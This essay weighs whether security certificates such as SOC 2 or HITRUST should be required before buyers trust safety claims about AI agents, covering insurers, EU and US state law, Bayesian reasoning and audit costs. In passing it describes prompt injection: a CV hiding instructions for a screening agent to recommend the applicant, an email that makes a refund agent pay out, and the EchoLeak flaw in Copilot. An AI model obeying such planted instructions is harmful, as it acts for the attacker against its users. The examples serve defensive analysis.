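Insurers ask questions about AI but seldom publish a rule. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that some have narrowed their AI cover or added scrutiny before they sell it. A consultant at EPC Group, which works mainly with Microsoft software, spoke to underwriters at six insurers and found that they asked about such things as a kill switch, human review and a named executive responsible for AI. ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 can supply some of that evidence, but the consultant doesn't report that any of the six insists on either. Insurers have reason to want more than a certificate. Proeve argues in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that software that scores AI systems for compliance teams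 doesn't reveal "the likelihood and cost of a liability loss".

No public rule governs how AI developers choose outside evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give evaluators access to confidential information typically do so through "bespoke contracts with terms rarely visible to the public". METR has a SOC 2 report on its testing platform. A developer could reasonably ask an evaluator for such a report before sharing secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether any developer requires one.

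These conditions apply to getting another security certificate, a place in a register or a government contract. None of them requires buyers in general to see a security certificate before believing that an agent is safe.

### What credit do laws give for certificates?

Under Article 42(2) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system with a qualifying cybersecurity certificate "shall be presumed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements" in Article 15 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 42*, current to July 2026). The provider doesn't have to prove compliance again unless somebody shows that the presumption is wrong.

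The certificate has to come from a scheme set up under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, with its references published in the EU's Official Journal, so an ordinary SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate doesn't qualify. The presumption applies only to the requirements the certificate covers. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires accuracy and robustness, and the Act's recitals, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, say the presumption doesn't affect those requirements.

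An agent that screens job applicants might have a certificate that covers logins and encryption. Its provider is then presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements for those two areas. The requirements also cover inputs designed to make a model err, such as a CV with hidden instructions to recommend the applicant. If the certifier didn't examine that attack, the provider has to show by other means that the agent resists it. The certificate also gives the provider no defence if the agent rejects qualified people by mistake.

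The July amendments added another way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital parts, now count as meeting those requirements if they satisfy that law's conditions. This saves providers from proving the same thing twice, but this route, too, does not cover accuracy or robustness.

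Colorado has repealed and replaced the best-known US law that gave companies legal credit for following an AI framework. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care". According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies could show this by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. LawFuel lists ISO 42001 as the alternative.

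Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026, before the old act had taken effect. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk programme and the affirmative defences, which can free a company from liability even if the accusation is true (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). GLACIS (2026), which sells compliance services, still recommends following NIST's framework and ISO 42001, but says this is "no longer a codified legal defense in Colorado". Older guides that advise companies to get ISO 42001 for legal protection in Colorado are out of date.

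Texas has a narrower defence. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that finds the violation through adversarial testing can use the defence without following any framework. That seems reasonable, because the testing uncovered the problem.

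A legal defence limits what a company owes after something goes wrong. It does not give anyone a reason to believe a safety claim, and it does little to help a shop that has already paid a fraudster.

### Why would safety depend on security?

The argument for requiring a certificate begins with the possibility that a test result no longer holds when the agent is used. Suppose the refund agent passes a demanding test in March and a shop is using it in June. The March result is relevant only if the shop has the same agent that was tested. The shop also needs accurate logs to check whether the agent still behaves as it did in the test. And a model provider's claim that criminals can't misuse its model can become false if someone steals the weights.

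HITRUST makes a version of this argument for its own condition. It reasons that AI-specific threats come on top of the ordinary ones, so an assessor can't judge an AI system's security without considering the application, cloud service and data centre beneath it. This is persuasive, because a filter against planted emails is no use if an intruder can switch it off.

A small calculation shows how much security can add to a test. Suppose an agent that passed the test has a 90% chance of being safe enough for the shop, and an agent that has changed in unknown ways has a 50% chance. If there is a 70% chance that the shop is using the tested version, the chance that its agent is safe is

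0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%.

If better control of changes raises the 70% to 95%, the result rises to 88%. But if nobody has tested the agent, both versions have a 50% chance of being safe, so better control of changes doesn't raise that chance.

### Do ordinary certificates protect the model, the logs and the weights?

All three audits cover changes to software, so a clean result makes it less likely that an intruder or a rogue programmer has replaced the model. But the seller or the model provider can still replace it openly, perhaps with only a manager's approval.

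Under the Cloud Security Alliance's more specific guidelines for model providers, the auditor should verify that model weights are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment". In a typical signing system, the provider computes a short code from the file of weights and signs it with a secret key. Before a server loads the file, it computes the code again and compares it with the signed one. If anyone has altered a single number in the weights, the codes won't match. A match would be good evidence that the provider is running the model it tested. The refund agent's seller can't make this check itself, because it never receives the weights and sees only the model's name.

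Logs get better protection, because ISO 27001's Annex A includes a control on keeping them safe (A.8.15) and a SOC 2 auditor can check who can edit or delete them. The best arrangement is to send a copy immediately to storage that even the seller's administrators can't overwrite. A buyer should still ask whether the audit covered the agent's own logs, since a seller could protect staff login records well but keep the agent's tool calls in a file that any engineer can change.

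For weight theft, the main issue is whether the audit covers every copy. An audit of a developer's commercial service can test who has access to the weights on the servers that answer customers, but miss a copy on a research computer. That is why the alliance wants training environments in scope. Many safety claims also don't depend on whether the weights are stolen. If someone steals the model behind the refund agent, criminals may use it to write better fraudulent emails, but the agent still behaves the same way.

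The argument is sound, but it supports requiring something narrower than a certificate. A seller may control its model changes perfectly without being certified, and a certified seller may have left the model out of its change records. Good security also does not replace tests of the model. The alliance's guidelines describe adversarial testing, bias detection and robustness evaluation as critical for threats that "cannot be captured by standard security testing".

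### How much does a buyer learn from the certificate?

A certificate can also be evidence that a seller is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often safe sellers get certified than unsafe ones. Nobody has measured those rates for AI agents, so the figures here are invented.

Let *s* be the share of sellers that are safe, *a* the share of safe sellers that hold the certificate, and *b* the share of unsafe sellers that hold it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a certified seller is safe is

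P(safe | certificate) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

With the same rates as in the earlier example of careful and careless sellers (half are safe, and 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones hold the certificate),

P(safe | certificate) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) ≈ 51%

P(safe | no certificate) = 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.05) ≈ 33%.

Of 1,000 sellers, 475 safe ones and 450 unsafe ones have the certificate, while 25 safe ones and 50 unsafe ones do not. A buyer who requires the certificate avoids 50 of the 500 unsafe sellers and loses 25 of the 500 safe ones. The rule helps somewhat, since two-thirds of the sellers it excludes are unsafe, but almost half of the 925 remaining sellers are also unsafe.

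The result is lopsided because so few sellers lack certificates. The average chance of safety across all the sellers has to stay at 50%, so the 925 with certificates need to be only a little over one point above it to offset the 75 without, who are 17 points below. Passing a filter that nearly everyone passes can therefore be nearly useless as evidence, even when failing it is informative.

Different rates can change the answer a lot.

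| Safe sellers certified | Unsafe sellers certified | Chance of safety with certificate | Chance of safety without | Share of sellers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% | 55% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% | 30% |

In the second row, auditors turn away most unsafe sellers, so the certificate is a useful guide. In the third, auditors are just as strict, but the audit costs so much that many safe sellers go without it. A certified seller is then fairly likely to be safe, but so are over a third of the sellers the buyer rejects. The last row shows adverse selection, as with TRUSTe's privacy seal, and a buyer who required the certificate would do worse than one who picked at random.

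The share of sellers that are safe to begin with also matters. If it is 90% and the rates are those in the first row, a seller without the certificate still has an 82% chance of being safe. Rejecting that seller would usually be a mistake if the buyer had no other reason for doubt.

Making the certificate compulsory would also change the rates. Suppose 20 of the 25 safe sellers without a certificate, and 40 of the 50 unsafe ones, get certified because of the rule. Then 495 of the 985 certified sellers are safe, so the chance that a certified seller is safe falls from just over 51% to just over 50%. Unless auditors become stricter as demand grows, the rule removes most of the information a certificate gives about a seller's safety.

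A good test of the agent is much stronger evidence of safety than the certificate. If 90% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe ones pass the test, a pass raises the chance that an agent is safe from 50% to 82%. Adding the certificate, at the first row's rates, raises that to about 83%, assuming the two results are otherwise unrelated. The certificate would contribute more by helping ensure that the tested agent isn't replaced, but only if the audit covered that.

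### What would the requirement cost?

An audit costs much the same however many customers a seller has. If a SOC 2 examination and the work around it cost $30,000 a year, a seller with 1,000 customers spends $30 per customer, while one with 12 spends $2,500. The smaller seller may have to choose between the audit and better tests of its agent, and it will choose the audit if buyers insist on one.

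Governments know that certification can burden small firms. The Scottish Government describes IASME Cyber Assurance, a British scheme created because small firms needed an affordable alternative to ISO 27001. But a firm must first hold another certificate, Cyber Essentials. In the United States, a Senate committee's 2025 defence bill called for a report on how small businesses cope with the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*). FedRAMP said its priority route for AI normally required demand from five large agencies. That requirement also favoured companies that were already well known.

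HITRUST certifies only AI systems in use, so evaluation organisations can't get its AI certificate for their evaluation work, and neither can a company's model development team. Requiring this certificate from everyone behind a safety claim would disqualify the people who built the model and the people who tested it. They could get a SOC 2 report instead, but a university group that spends three weeks on a test has no obvious reason to buy one.

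Whether an evaluator needs strong security depends on what it holds. A team with a copy of the weights or unpublished methods for breaking the model should have to show that it can protect them. A team that sends 500 emails to the refund agent from an ordinary customer account has little worth stealing.

Warnings need different treatment from reassurances. If a researcher without a certificate shows that a particular email causes the agent to make a payment, the seller can test the claim by sending the same email. Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak flaw in its Copilot assistant because outside researchers had demonstrated it, and it didn't matter whether those researchers were certified. A buyer who accepts safety claims only from certified sources should still listen to anyone who reports a danger.

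### Will buyers mistake security for safety?

Organisations that issue security approvals often warn against reading too much into them. A FedRAMP authorization is "not an endorsement of a product or service", according to the memorandum published by FedRAMP. HITRUST's certificate covers cybersecurity, and HITRUST lists AI safety, which it defines as "ensuring the AI system does not harm individuals", as a separate risk (HITRUST).

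Requiring a certificate first works against those warnings, because buyers can treat it as sufficient when a purchasing form has a box for the certificate and none for test results. American agencies have a further reason not to ask for more, since they must presume that a FedRAMP security assessment is adequate at its approved impact level. To require more security, an agency has to show a "demonstrable need" or find that the existing evidence is seriously deficient. Under new rules that FedRAMP (2026) previewed in May, agencies would also have to notify FedRAMP whenever they request material beyond what it requires from a certified service.

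The presumption applies to security, so agencies can still ask how often an agent makes the wrong decision. But a busy official will find it easier to accept the package than to ask for something extra and then report the request.

### A requirement that fits the claim

A buyer can get most of the benefit of mandatory certification by requiring the security evidence that a particular safety claim needs, and accepting a certificate as one way to provide it. Britain does this with Cyber Essentials when it lets bidders show equivalent controls. This approach would let a small seller with good records compete and would stop a large seller from submitting a certificate for the wrong product.

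The shop's owner could first ask for the refund agent's test results and the versions of the model, instructions and tools tested. The seller would then have to show that those versions are still in use, that it will test any replacement before switching to it, and that nobody can edit the agent's logs unnoticed. A SOC 2 report might provide all of this evidence if its scope and controls covered the agent. Otherwise, the seller could show the owner its release records and the permission settings on its logs, which would take an afternoon and cost far less than another audit.
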